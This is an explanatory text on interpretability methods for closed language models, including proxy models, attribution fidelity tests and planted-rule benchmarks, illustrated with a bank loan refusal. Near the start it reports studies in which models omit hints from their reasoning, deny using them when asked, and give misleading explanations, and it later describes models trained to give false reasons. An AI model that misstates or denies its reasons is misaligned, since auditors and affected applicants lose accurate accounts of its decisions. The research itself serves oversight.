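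Whether a model's reasoning shows its use of a hint also depends on how difficult the hint is to use. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the evaluation group METR (2025) replaced simple hints with ones that took several steps to work out. Models then almost always showed those steps in their reasoning. A model can follow a professor's suggestion without writing anything about it, but it is much less able to carry out a long calculation without writing it down. This gives some reassurance that written reasoning will show complicated causes, but less that it will show simple ones such as an applicant's name or postcode, which are among the causes that matter most in a lending decision.

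Asking a follow-up question may not reveal a reason the model left out. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) reports that models denied relying on hints even when the prompt allowed them to use the hints and asked directly about unusual content.

A model's stated reasons can still help people predict what it will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this with 18 models, including versions of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5. A second model tried to predict the first model's answers to altered versions of a question, with and without the first model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations produced between 11 and 37 per cent of the largest possible improvement in accuracy. For example, if predictions were right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation, 25 per cent of the possible improvement would raise that to 85 per cent.

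The explanations also helped more than those written by other models, including stronger models. This suggests that models have some information about their own behaviour that an outside reader of the question lacks. However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were seriously misleading.

These findings are compatible with the low rates in the hint experiments. An explanation of how a model usually treats income and debt can predict many of its decisions but leave out an unusual influence on one of them, which may be the decision to reject the applicant.

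A stated reason is therefore most useful as a hypothesis to test. If the bank model's stated reason for a refusal is low income, the explainer can change the income in the file, run the model repeatedly and count the refusals. The explainer should also test the sentences in the file that the stated reason leaves out. If removing the missed payment lowers refusals from 80 in 100 to 55 in 100, income was at most part of the reason.

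## Studying an open model in place of a closed one

Studying another model can suggest what to test on a closed model, as can the closed model's own stated reasons. Anyone can download an open model such as Llama or Qwen, give it the same file that the bank's closed model received, and apply methods that the closed model's interface doesn't allow. A *proxy model* is an accessible model that an explainer studies in place of the target. The explainer computes attributions, gradients or other internal measurements on the proxy and assumes that they also hold for the target.

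Using an open model as a proxy can save a lot of money. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate that explaining 50 GPT-4o answers with LIME, at 1,000 altered prompts each, takes 50,000 queries and costs more than $100. By contrast, open models with up to 8 billion parameters run on a single consumer graphics card.

### Imitations and independent models

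An explainer can collect the target's outputs and train a proxy to match them, which is called *distillation*. ESCI's first network imitates the target more loosely, since it scores answers instead of writing them.

Training of this kind rewards the proxy only for matching outputs, so the proxy may use income where the target uses postcode if the two are closely related. Rezaee and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained ESCI's network only to tell GPT-4o mini's answers from those of people and other models. Given an answer sentence, the network ranked its true source above a distractor on the same topic in 57.2 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Also training it to match parts of prompts with parts of answers raised this to 95.4 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the test cases, so even the higher figure shows only that the network recognised logical connections,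 which may differ from what GPT-4o mini relied on.

An independent proxy is not trained on the target's outputs. The argument for using one is that language models learn from similar text and often behave alike, but they may still respond to different parts of a prompt.

### Scoring a closed model's answer with an open one

An independent proxy model can compute the probability of an existing answer under a new prompt, which chat interfaces usually cannot do. In *RoPE-LIME* (2026), Picov and Goru query the closed model once and keep its answer. The proxy, an open model, then computes that answer's probability under each altered prompt, and a weighted linear fit like LIME's converts the probabilities into attributions.

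The test used 50 general-knowledge questions, each with its five most influential words labelled by hand. GPT-4o mini supplied the answers, and a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters ran the remaining steps. The method scored 0.508 on F1, which combines the share of selected words that were correct with the share of correct words that were selected. An earlier method that queried GPT-4o mini for every altered prompt scored 0.368. Because people chose the labels, the test measures plausibility, not fidelity to GPT-4o mini.

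Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, compared proxies with the target itself. Their target, Llama 3.1 70B, is open, so they could compute its own leave-one-out attributions. Smaller Llama models then scored the same answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the attributions from a proxy with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with the target's, and those from a proxy with 1 billion had a correlation of 0.88. These proxies came from the target's own family, an advantage that someone studying GPT or Claude does not have. The paper's fast methods also agreed better with human labels than with the target's attributions, which is a good reason not to use human labels in place of those attributions.

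### Same answer, different attributions

Suppose the bank's model and an open proxy both give "refuse" a probability of 0.80, and the explainer removes one sentence at a time from the file.

| Sentence removed | Bank's model: probability of refusal | Attribution | Proxy: probability of refusal | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0.55 | 1.19 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Income | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.39 |

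The two models agree exactly on the whole file, but an applicant who received the proxy's explanation would blame the wrong sentence. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski and colleagues measured how well models agree on both the result and its explanation. They compared eleven models from four families: four versions of Llama, four of Qwen, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

The comparison works through an interface because of a property of log-odds. A language model computes a raw score s, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, so

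log P(yes) = s(yes) − C

where C is the logarithm of that sum. Calculating C takes the scores of the whole vocabulary, and an interface lists only a few tokens. But C is the same for every token at a given point in the text, so it disappears from the difference:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = [s(yes) − C] − [s(no) − C] = s(yes) − s(no)

If removing a sentence makes the model more likely to begin with "Based on", the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" both fall, but the log-odds change only if one word becomes more likely relative to the other.

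For each pair of models, the researchers calculated r², the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a linear function of the other's explains. *Prediction fidelity* is the r² between the two models' log-odds on whole prompts. *Attribution fidelity* is the r² between the changes in their log-odds when the researchers remove the same piece of text. If one model's numbers are always three times the other's, r² is still 1, which is useful because the models' scales differ widely. GPT-4.1's log-odds on BoolQ can exceed 30, while those of the smallest Llama stay below 10.

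The table gives medians over pairs of models. WinoGrande is a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles. The attention figures use the average attention from a model's final position to each piece of text. The researchers could compute this for only five open models.

| What they compared | BoolQ, sentences removed | BoolQ, words removed | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.224 |
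| Attributions | 0.451 | 0.168 | 0.152 |
| Attention | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.852 |
| One model's attention with another's attributions | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

Attribution fidelity on BoolQ sentences varied widely between pairs of models, from 0.031 to 0.826. The highest value was for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models released a few months apart. The median for pairs of an open model and a closed or remotely hosted one was 0.404. Pairs from the same family had a slightly higher median than pairs from different families, 0.489 against 0.439.

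Random variation is too small to explain the disagreement. When the researchers ran every model five more times, the results were consistent enough that random variation alone would have left an r² of at least 0.913 for any pair. Only part of the median r² of 0.451 reflects agreement about content. Shuffling one model's attributions among segments with the same role in the prompt, the same correct answer and the same answers from both models still left an r² of 0.175. Most of that came from the question, because deleting it moves any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage alone, the median was 0.404 and shuffling left only 0.017, so the models shared some sensitivity to the content of the sentences.

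A proxy's attention can mislead anyone studying its internals. The open models attended to much the same text, but their attention hardly predicted which way removing a sentence would push the answer, partly because attention is never negative, while attributions can be. Average attention predicted the size of the effect better, with an r² of 0.199. A better internal guide was how far the model's final representation moved when a passage sentence was removed, which had an r² of 0.425 with the size of another model's attribution. Neither measure shows whether a sentence counted for or against the applicant.

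### Holding the correct answer fixed

Chlenski and colleagues show that two competent models' log-odds can correlate highly on BoolQ just because some questions have the answer "true" and others "false". Both models give mostly positive log-odds to the first group and mostly negative log-odds to the second, which is enough to produce the correlation. Attributions are differences between two log-odds for the same question, so the gap between the groups does not raise their correlation. It is therefore too simple to conclude that the models agree on what to answer and disagree on why.

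| BoolQ questions included | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly closes among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses when the comparison is also limited to questions both models got right. The last two rows exaggerate the reversal somewhat, because keeping only correct answers leaves log-odds on one side of zero, and a narrower range tends to lower r². Even so, much of the apparent agreement on predictions was agreement about which answer was right, and models that gave the same answer often differed in how strongly they favoured it.

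Prediction fidelity can still help identify the best proxy among several candidates, but not whether that proxy is good enough. Across the 55 pairs of models, its ranking was almost the same as attribution fidelity's, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

An average over thousands of prompts may not describe the one an applicant cares about. The best open proxy for GPT-4o in these experiments was Qwen 2.5 14B, and the researchers looked for prompts on which its attributions were more reliable. For each prompt, they calculated how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single passage sentence:

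support = largest value of (attribution × sign of Qwen's log-odds)

A sentence counts positively when it favours the answer Qwen gave. In the third of prompts with the most support, Qwen's most influential passage sentence was also GPT-4o's 82 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent in the other two thirds. In the top third, a sentence chosen at random would have matched GPT-4o's 29 per cent of the time, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would have matched 63 per cent of the time. Qwen therefore improved on simple word matching, but by less than the 82 per cent alone suggests.

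Calculating support requires no access to the target, so an explainer can do it before deciding whether to trust the proxy. Confidence worked badly as an alternative. The next table shows the median match between Qwen and six target models for each way the researchers ranked prompts.

| Prompts ranked by | Same top sentence, top third | Same top sentence, the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's support | 82% | 49% |
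| Qwen's confidence | 57% | 61% |
| Target's confidence | 66% | 58% |

A model can be very confident without depending on any one sentence, for instance when several sentences make the same point.

Qwen answered "true" to more than four fifths of the high-support prompts, usually because one sentence stated the fact in question. High support helped much less for "false" answers, with matches of 53 to 68 per cent across the six targets. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out. This matters for a refused applicant because a refusal can also depend on missing information. If the bank's model refuses because the file contains no proof of income, there is no sentence to remove.

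The proxy also did poorly on the target's mistakes unless it made them too. When a target was wrong and Qwen was right, which is when an auditor most needs an explanation, the two models' top sentences matched only 40 to 49 per cent of the time, even with high support.

### Checking a proxy before relying on it

The practical rule is to measure agreement on attributions before carrying an explanation over.

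1. Choose a sample of cases similar to the one that needs explaining.
2. Remove the same pieces of text from each case on both models, and calculate both sets of attributions.
3. Calculate r² and how often the two models have the same top feature. Compare the second figure with a simple baseline such as word overlap.
4. Use the proxy only for the kinds of case on which it agreed with the target.

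Liu, Yu and colleagues built a similar check into their method. They use a statistical test on up to 50 sample inputs to decide whether explanations from the proxy reach at least 90 per cent of the fidelity of explanations computed on the target. The explainer then uses the proxy for each new input on which the two models give the same answer, and the target for the rest. With GPT-4o as the target, Qwen proxies with 7 and 14 billion parameters passed the 90 per cent threshold, and the method cut costs by up to 88 per cent.

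This looks much better than an r² of 0.45, but the measure is more lenient. Fidelity here is how often the fitted explanation predicts the target's answer on altered inputs. If the target keeps its original answer on 85 of 100 altered copies, an explanation that always predicts that answer is 85 per cent accurate without identifying any relevant words. If a direct explanation reaches 92 per cent, the explanation that identifies none has more than nine tenths of its fidelity.

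One of their own experiments shows how much the comparison matters. They used explanations to decide which worked examples to delete from GPT-4o's prompts without losing much accuracy. Averaged over eight tasks, they could delete 60 per cent of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations and 55 per cent using explanations from proxies, or 92 per cent as many. But they could delete 46 per cent by choosing at random, so the proxies' explanations gave about two thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own gave. That may be enough for shortening a prompt, where a mistake does little harm, but it is weaker support for telling someone why a bank refused them.

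Checking a proxy also takes queries. With text-only access, a 15-sentence file requires 1,600 answers, so a check on 20 files requires 32,000. The same queries would explain those 20 decisions directly. The check is worthwhile for an auditor with hundreds of similar decisions to explain. Someone with a single decision would do better to use the proxy to choose a few sentences and then test those on the target, which takes 100 answers for the whole file and another 100 for each sentence removed. The shortlist needs a few extra sentences because the proxy's ranking is imperfect. In *AttriBoT*, the ten passages that the 8-billion-parameter Llama ranked highest included 85 per cent of those with exceptionally large effects on the 70-billion-parameter model.

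### Tracing a decision to training examples

Sometimes it helps to know which training data led the model to its decision. *Training-data attribution* scores each training example by its influence on one output. For the refused applicant, it might point to a group of old loan records that contain errors.

Many of these methods use gradients that show how training on an example would change the model's weights. An old record gets a high score if training on it would move the weights in a direction that makes this refusal more likely. Outsiders can't compute these gradients for a closed model, so Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, trained proxy models on the target's training data and computed the scores on those. They considered explainers who know only the target's general architecture, who can only query it, who have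 both kinds of access, or who have neither. They also tried computing the scores on proxies without training them first.

The researchers tested the scores by retraining the target design on 50 random subsets of the data and recording how its outputs changed. They then added up the scores of the examples in each subset and checked whether the totals ranked the 50 outputs correctly. They measured this with a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The table shows some of the results for three targets: a ResNet-9 that classified photographs of cats and dogs, a Music Transformer that generated piano music, and a GPT-2 model trained further on Wikipedia text.

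| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | Ordinary training | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same design | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| ResNet-9 | Narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1 | 0.458 | 0.456 |
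| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 | 0.454 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | 9 layers | 1.49 | 0.287 | 0.300 |
| GPT-2 | Same design | 1 | 0.169 | 0.167 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.168 |

A similar design mattered more than a similar size. TinyResNet has 1.5 per cent as many parameters as the target but did twice as well as ResNet-18. Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture family is enough to make the approach workable. ResNet-18 complicates that conclusion, because it is also a residual network, and an outsider who knew only the target's family might well have chosen it.

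Distillation made the proxies' outputs more like the target's but barely changed the scores. Two networks can give nearly the same answers while their weights respond differently to the same example. Query access to a closed model therefore did little to make up for not knowing its design.

The strangest result is that GPT-2 as downloaded, without training on the Wikipedia text, scored 0.182, slightly above the 0.161 of the version trained on it. The scores evidently contain information about how the examples relate to one another that does not depend on what a particular trained model learned. Zhang and colleagues point out that the test does not isolate what one model learned either, because it retrains the target many times and so evaluates a design and its training data. It therefore does not evaluate the single finished model that produced an applicant's refusal.

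Proxies may be better suited to broader questions about data. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), switching between training datasets had much the same effect on the test losses of a model with 57 million parameters as on those of a model with 760 million, although training the small model took 175 times less computing power. How closely the effects matched depended on the test set and the size of the proxy. A bank could use such experiments to compare sources of data before training an expensive model, but average losses do not show which training records led a model to refuse a particular applicant.

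Zhang and colleagues assume in all their experiments that the explainer has the full training data. They point to laws that require more openness, such as the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. But a summary contains no individual records to score. An auditor with confidential access to the bank's records could use a proxy to pick out suspicious ones, and the bank could then retrain its model without them to see whether the decision changes.

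## Testing fidelity and what more access adds

Retraining a model without suspicious records would directly test whether those records influenced a decision, but few explainers can retrain the model. Most tests of attributions alter the input instead, because nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a large model's decision. The assumption is that changing features with high attributions should affect the output more than changing the others. Many attribution methods also work by changing features, so a method can score better on a test that makes the same changes it does.

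All these tests compare an explanation with the model rather than with actual outcomes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a linear surrogate to imitate a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate's R² was 0.92 against the network's predictions but 0.67 against the actual costs, while a linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78.

### Deletion and insertion curves

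For a *deletion curve*, the explainer replaces features one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and records the output after each step. An *insertion curve* starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order. The result is the area under the curve, which for d features is

area = (1/d) × Σ output after k steps, for k = 1 to d

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) explains that if the output is the probability of the model's answer, a lower area under the curve is better for deletion and a higher area is better for insertion. In the loan example, the output is the score, and removing the reasons for the refusal should raise it, so a higher average is better.

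The table shows tests of two rankings of the loan features. The first comes from attributions relative to the reference applicant (−20, −11 and −9). The second comes from integrated gradients with zeros as the reference, which gave −22 for loans, −6 for missed payments and +30 for income.

| Order of removal | Scores, reference applicant's values | Average | Scores, zeros | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
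| Income, loans, missed payments | 22, 36, 42 | 33.3 | −28, 0, 0 | −9.3 |
| Loans, missed payments, income | 16, 22, 42 | 26.7 | 30, 30, 0 | 20 |

Each ranking outperforms the other when the test uses the same reference as the method that produced it, so an explainer who reported only one half of the table could make either method look better.

*Back to the Baseline* shows the same effect on a larger scale, with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 photographs. The paper also proves it for linear models. If the test replaces features with zeros, each removal changes the output by the feature's coefficient times its value, so integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE produce the best possible order. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 instead, the average change is half the coefficient, whatever the feature's value, so plain gradients and SmoothGrad are best.

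Insertion rankings were more stable across 11 kinds of replacement, but that may not make them more reliable. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from steps where the images were very unlike real photographs, so a method could score well by quickly making the image look normal again. The classifier also gave confident answers to most images made entirely of replacement values, which suggests these values are not neutral. The paper's alternative is an artificial image that brings one of the model's last layers to zero, but generating it requires access to that layer.

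Some researchers try to avoid tests that obviously favour one method. The test in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces pixels with the dataset's average colour rather than black, because integrated gradients often uses black as its baseline. This removes one unfair advantage, although the average colour is still a choice.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, instead train a network to produce attributions with the largest possible insertion area. They report that these attributions also do well on other measures. Those results are more informative than the high insertion area, since the network was trained to maximize it.

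Even the ranking with the best area may not start with the best set of features of every size. Møller and colleagues show that it does so only if each best set includes the next smaller one. Suppose two features matter only together and a third has a small effect alone. The best single feature is then the third, but the best pair is the other two, so no ranking can put both sets first. The curves also depend only on the order of the attributions, so −20, −11 and −9 give the same result as −20, −2 and −1.

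### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, researchers often test a selected set of words or sentences. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures for this in 2020:

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without the selection)

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(selection alone)

Here p is the probability of the original answer. A good selection has high comprehensiveness, meaning that p falls sharply when the selection is removed, and sufficiency near zero, meaning that p barely changes when only the selection is kept. In the bank's file, removing the missed-payment sentence lowered the probability of refusal from 0.80 to 0.55, so its comprehensiveness is 0.25. If the sentence alone gives a probability of 0.70, its sufficiency is 0.10.

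Both numbers can mislead. Comprehensiveness can be low for a missed payment because a late-payment fee elsewhere in the file also reveals it. And if the model refuses 70 per cent of empty files, the missed-payment sentence contributed nothing to the 0.70, so the explainer should test an empty file too. Huang and Chan also point out that a text with most of its words missing may be unlike anything in the training data.

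Zhao and Shan's 2024 alternative removes words less abruptly. It keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's attribution, replaces it with zeros otherwise, and measures how much the output probabilities change. However, Huang and Chan found that methods that assign higher attributions on average kept more of the text and so got better sufficiency scores.

Suppose one method gives three sentences the attributions 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09. The second list is the first one squared, so both methods rank the sentences identically. But the first keeps 1.5 sentences on average and the second only 0.89. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every attribution s to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

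(1/m) × Σ s^α = π

Here m is the number of words or sentences. With a target of 0.5, α is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second, and the two lists become the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

Before the correction, random attributions scored 0.132 on sufficiency for film reviews with Llama, higher than the 0.089 of the best established method. They had kept 80 words on average, compared with about 20 for most gradient methods. With equal amounts of text, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency score on both Llama and Mistral.

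The corrected comprehensiveness measure gave less reassuring results, with random attributions still beating three of the eight other methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both models, but they acknowledge that its design suits measures of this kind. The test also requires altering embeddings and reading probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which an outsider with only a chat interface cannot do.

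### Infidelity

*Infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the sizes of attributions as well as their order. It compares the change that the attributions predict with the change that actually occurs:

infidelity = average of [ Σ I_i × a_i − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

I is a random change to the input, I_i is the amount subtracted from feature i, and a_i is that feature's attribution per unit. Lower values of the measure are better. When the loan features move to their reference values, I_i × a_i is the attribution in points. For example, the Shapley values predict a difference of −11 for restoring loans alone, but the actual difference is 2 − 16 = −14, so the squared error is 9.

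| Attributions | Restoring one feature at a time | All eight combinations equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: −20, −14, −12 | 0 | 9 |
| Shapley: −20, −11, −9 | 6 | 4.5 |

Leave-one-out scores perfectly if the test also changes one feature at a time, but worse than Shapley values if the test uses all combinations of features. The explainer should choose changes that match how the explanation will be used. For example, an applicant who can correct only one entry on a form needs an explanation tested by changing one feature at a time.

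A related test in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* changes 100 random sets of pixels, each covering about 5 per cent of the image, and correlates each set's total attribution with the resulting drop in the prediction. Unlike infidelity, this test is unaffected by the scale of the attributions.

### Removing features and retraining

If a classifier fails on an image with missing pixels, the missing information may be responsible, or the classifier may be confused by the holes. Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, tries to separate the two:

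1. Compute attributions for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered images.
4. Measure how much less accurate it is than the original.

The new classifier can adapt to the missing pixels, so a large drop in accuracy suggests that those pixels held useful information. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), the original experiments found that many popular methods were no better than random.

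That result is not conclusive, because the retrained model can learn to use different information. If the bank's form records the number of loans twice, removing one copy and retraining does not reduce accuracy, even if the original model used only that copy. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the position of the missing pixels is also a clue. If a method marks a bird precisely, removing the marked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole from which the new classifier can still recognise the bird, so precise attributions may appear worse than vague ones.

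*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant, ROAD, that hides the shape of the removed region by filling it with noisy values interpolated from nearby pixels. This works only for images. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that processing the attributions without using any information about the model still changes ROAD's scores.

Both tests also evaluate a method over a whole dataset. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) points out that ROAR takes a lot of computation and is unsuitable for judging a single explanation. A bank could use ROAR to choose between methods, but not to tell an applicant whether a particular explanation is faithful.

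### When methods disagree

Without a definitive test, many people compare several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about whether the top features matched, and also about those features' order and signs.

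Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP and four based on gradients. The amount of disagreement varied greatly with the data.

| Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' records, 7 features | All 15 pairs of methods, on a neural network | 10 pairs ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants |
| News articles, top 11 words | Most pairs of methods | Fewer than 10% of the words had the same rank |
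| Photographs, patches | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixels | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

In a separate survey, participants had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Much of this disagreement arises because some methods measure slopes, while others multiply slopes by distances. On the tabular data, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure slopes, agreed well with each other. So did integrated gradients and gradient times input, which multiply slopes by distances, but the two groups disagreed. In the loan example, income's slope of +10 and its attribution of −20 are both correct.

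Later work has focused on why explanation methods disagree. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement mainly to differences in how methods treat interactions and correlated features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement reveals a problem only if both methods are meant to compute the same quantity. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and remove those features in the same way. If one method gives different rankings on repeated runs with the same settings, the problem lies in that method.

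Agreement between explanation methods is useful but limited evidence that their explanations are faithful. *XALIGN* (2026) compared TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME on German credit data and found similar patterns for the duration and amount of the loan. This makes it less likely that the patterns are artefacts of one technique. But methods can share a fault, for instance if they all test the model on impossible applicants. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree on them. Agreement on such a model is weaker evidence of faithfulness because it partly reflects the training.

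### What attributions cannot guarantee

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that better testing cannot remove. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input being explained and its output for the reference. Linearity is another name for the additivity of Shapley values. Together, these properties mean that if a model adds up a separate function for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

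In an imaginary example of what goes wrong, three lenders each add a separate income term to the rest of the score, and all three give the applicant the same score at €30,000 and at €50,000.

| Lender | Score at €30,000 | Score at €35,000 | Score at €50,000 | Attribution for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 22 | −20 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 22 | −20 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 22 | −20 |

An extra €5,000 would help the applicant at lender A, make no difference at B and hurt them at C. The attribution is −20 in all three cases, because completeness determines it from only the model's outputs for the baseline and for the applicant.

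The theorem extends this to any rule for inferring a model's local behaviour from its attributions. Suppose an analyst uses such a rule to decide whether a small increase in income would help. *Sensitivity* is the rate of correct "yes" answers that the rule guarantees for every model where the increase would help. *Specificity* is the rate of correct "no" answers that it guarantees for every model where it would not. Then

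sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin does equally well, with a half for each.

The proof needs two main assumptions. First, the possible models must be varied enough that behaviour near the applicant does not determine behaviour further away. Neural networks meet this condition. Second, the reference must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the question concerns. If the analyst knows the lender's formula is a straight line, the first assumption fails, and dividing −20 by the distance of −2 gives the correct slope of 10.

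The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every such model. Attributions may still divide up the score correctly, and they may still be useful for the models people actually train. The theorem also does not cover plain gradients, which are not complete and do describe the model's behaviour very close to the applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. One query at €35,000 distinguishes the three lenders. Checking every possible small change takes many more queries, about 20,000 in one of the paper's examples, but the explainer can choose the number to suit the accuracy required. Direct queries seem better when the applicant has a specific change in mind, while attributions remain useful for deciding which changes to try.

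*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof about features that carry nearly the same information. Equally good models may rely on either of two such features, so a ranking that covers every pair of features and is faithful to each model must change from model to model. This instability matters to a bank that retrains its model every month, but it does not prevent a faithful explanation of one refusal by one finished model.

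### Models with planted rules

To test an explainer against known reasons, researchers can choose a rule, train a model to follow it, and check whether the explainer recovers the rule. The most informative recent test of this kind is *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to measure what access to a model's internals adds to querying it.

Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or detecting a policy violation. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and age. A randomly generated decision tree using one to four of these fields determined the correct answers. The researchers kept a model only if it followed its tree on more than 95 per cent of new cases.

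A third of the models learned to give the true reasons for their answers, a third to give false reasons based on unrelated fields, and a third to answer without reasons. This design matters because an apparent gain from an internal tool could come from information that a truthful model would have given if asked.

The test had four steps:

1. Draw ten random inputs and record the model's answers.
2. Add the output of at most one explanation tool for the same ten inputs.
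3. Have GPT-5.1 write down the rule that seems to fit.
4. Have GPT-4.1 apply that rule to 90 other inputs, and count how often it predicts the model's answer.

Zhong and colleagues also used F1 to measure how well the fields in the written rule matched the correct ones. The table gives averages in per cent. Only the second row used the models' stated reasons.

| Information added to the ten answers | Accuracy, no reasons | Accuracy, true reasons | Accuracy, false reasons | Right fields (F1), no reasons |
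|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Search through possible trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

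RelP is a gradient method that changes how the signal passes backwards through the layers. When no stated reasons were available, it raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and the score for finding the right fields by 16.8. Accuracy rose less because someone can know that price matters without knowing the exact price at which the decision changes. With trees that used four fields, RelP was 3.6 points more accurate than queries alone and 22.7 points better at finding the fields. It would therefore be more useful for learning which facts counted than for predicting the next decision.

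The other internal tools added almost nothing. The logit lens translates intermediate activations into predicted words, a sparse autoencoder splits activations into simpler components, and circuit tracing follows influences between such components. Zhong and colleagues compared some of these tools' scores with the planted rules and found that whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores, but at most about 2 per cent of the variation in scores from the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, not on whether that field affected the decision.

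True stated reasons were more useful than any internal tool, with an accuracy of 81.8 per cent. False ones lowered accuracy from 75.0 to 73.1 per cent, which is a small drop given the uncertainty of about 2 points in each figure. They also lowered the field score from 64.2 to 56.2. An explainer usually does not know whether a model's stated reasons are true, and the hint experiments on commercial models suggest that even a reasoning model often leaves out the cause that matters.

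The gain from gradients looks smaller beside the last row of the table, which shows a program that had only the ten answers but searched for decision trees consistent with them. Without stated reasons, this program achieved almost half of RelP's gain in accuracy, and with false reasons it nearly matched RelP. Better use of the same queries can therefore replace some internal access, at least when the form of the rule is known.

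Pando also restricts black-box explainers in ways that a real audit might not. The ten inputs were random, so the explainer could not change one field at a time. It also saw only hard labels, whereas the gradient methods measured slopes of the log-odds. An outsider who could choose inputs and see log-odds might find many of the same fields. RelP's advantage was about 10 points with three queries and shrank as the number of queries rose to 50.

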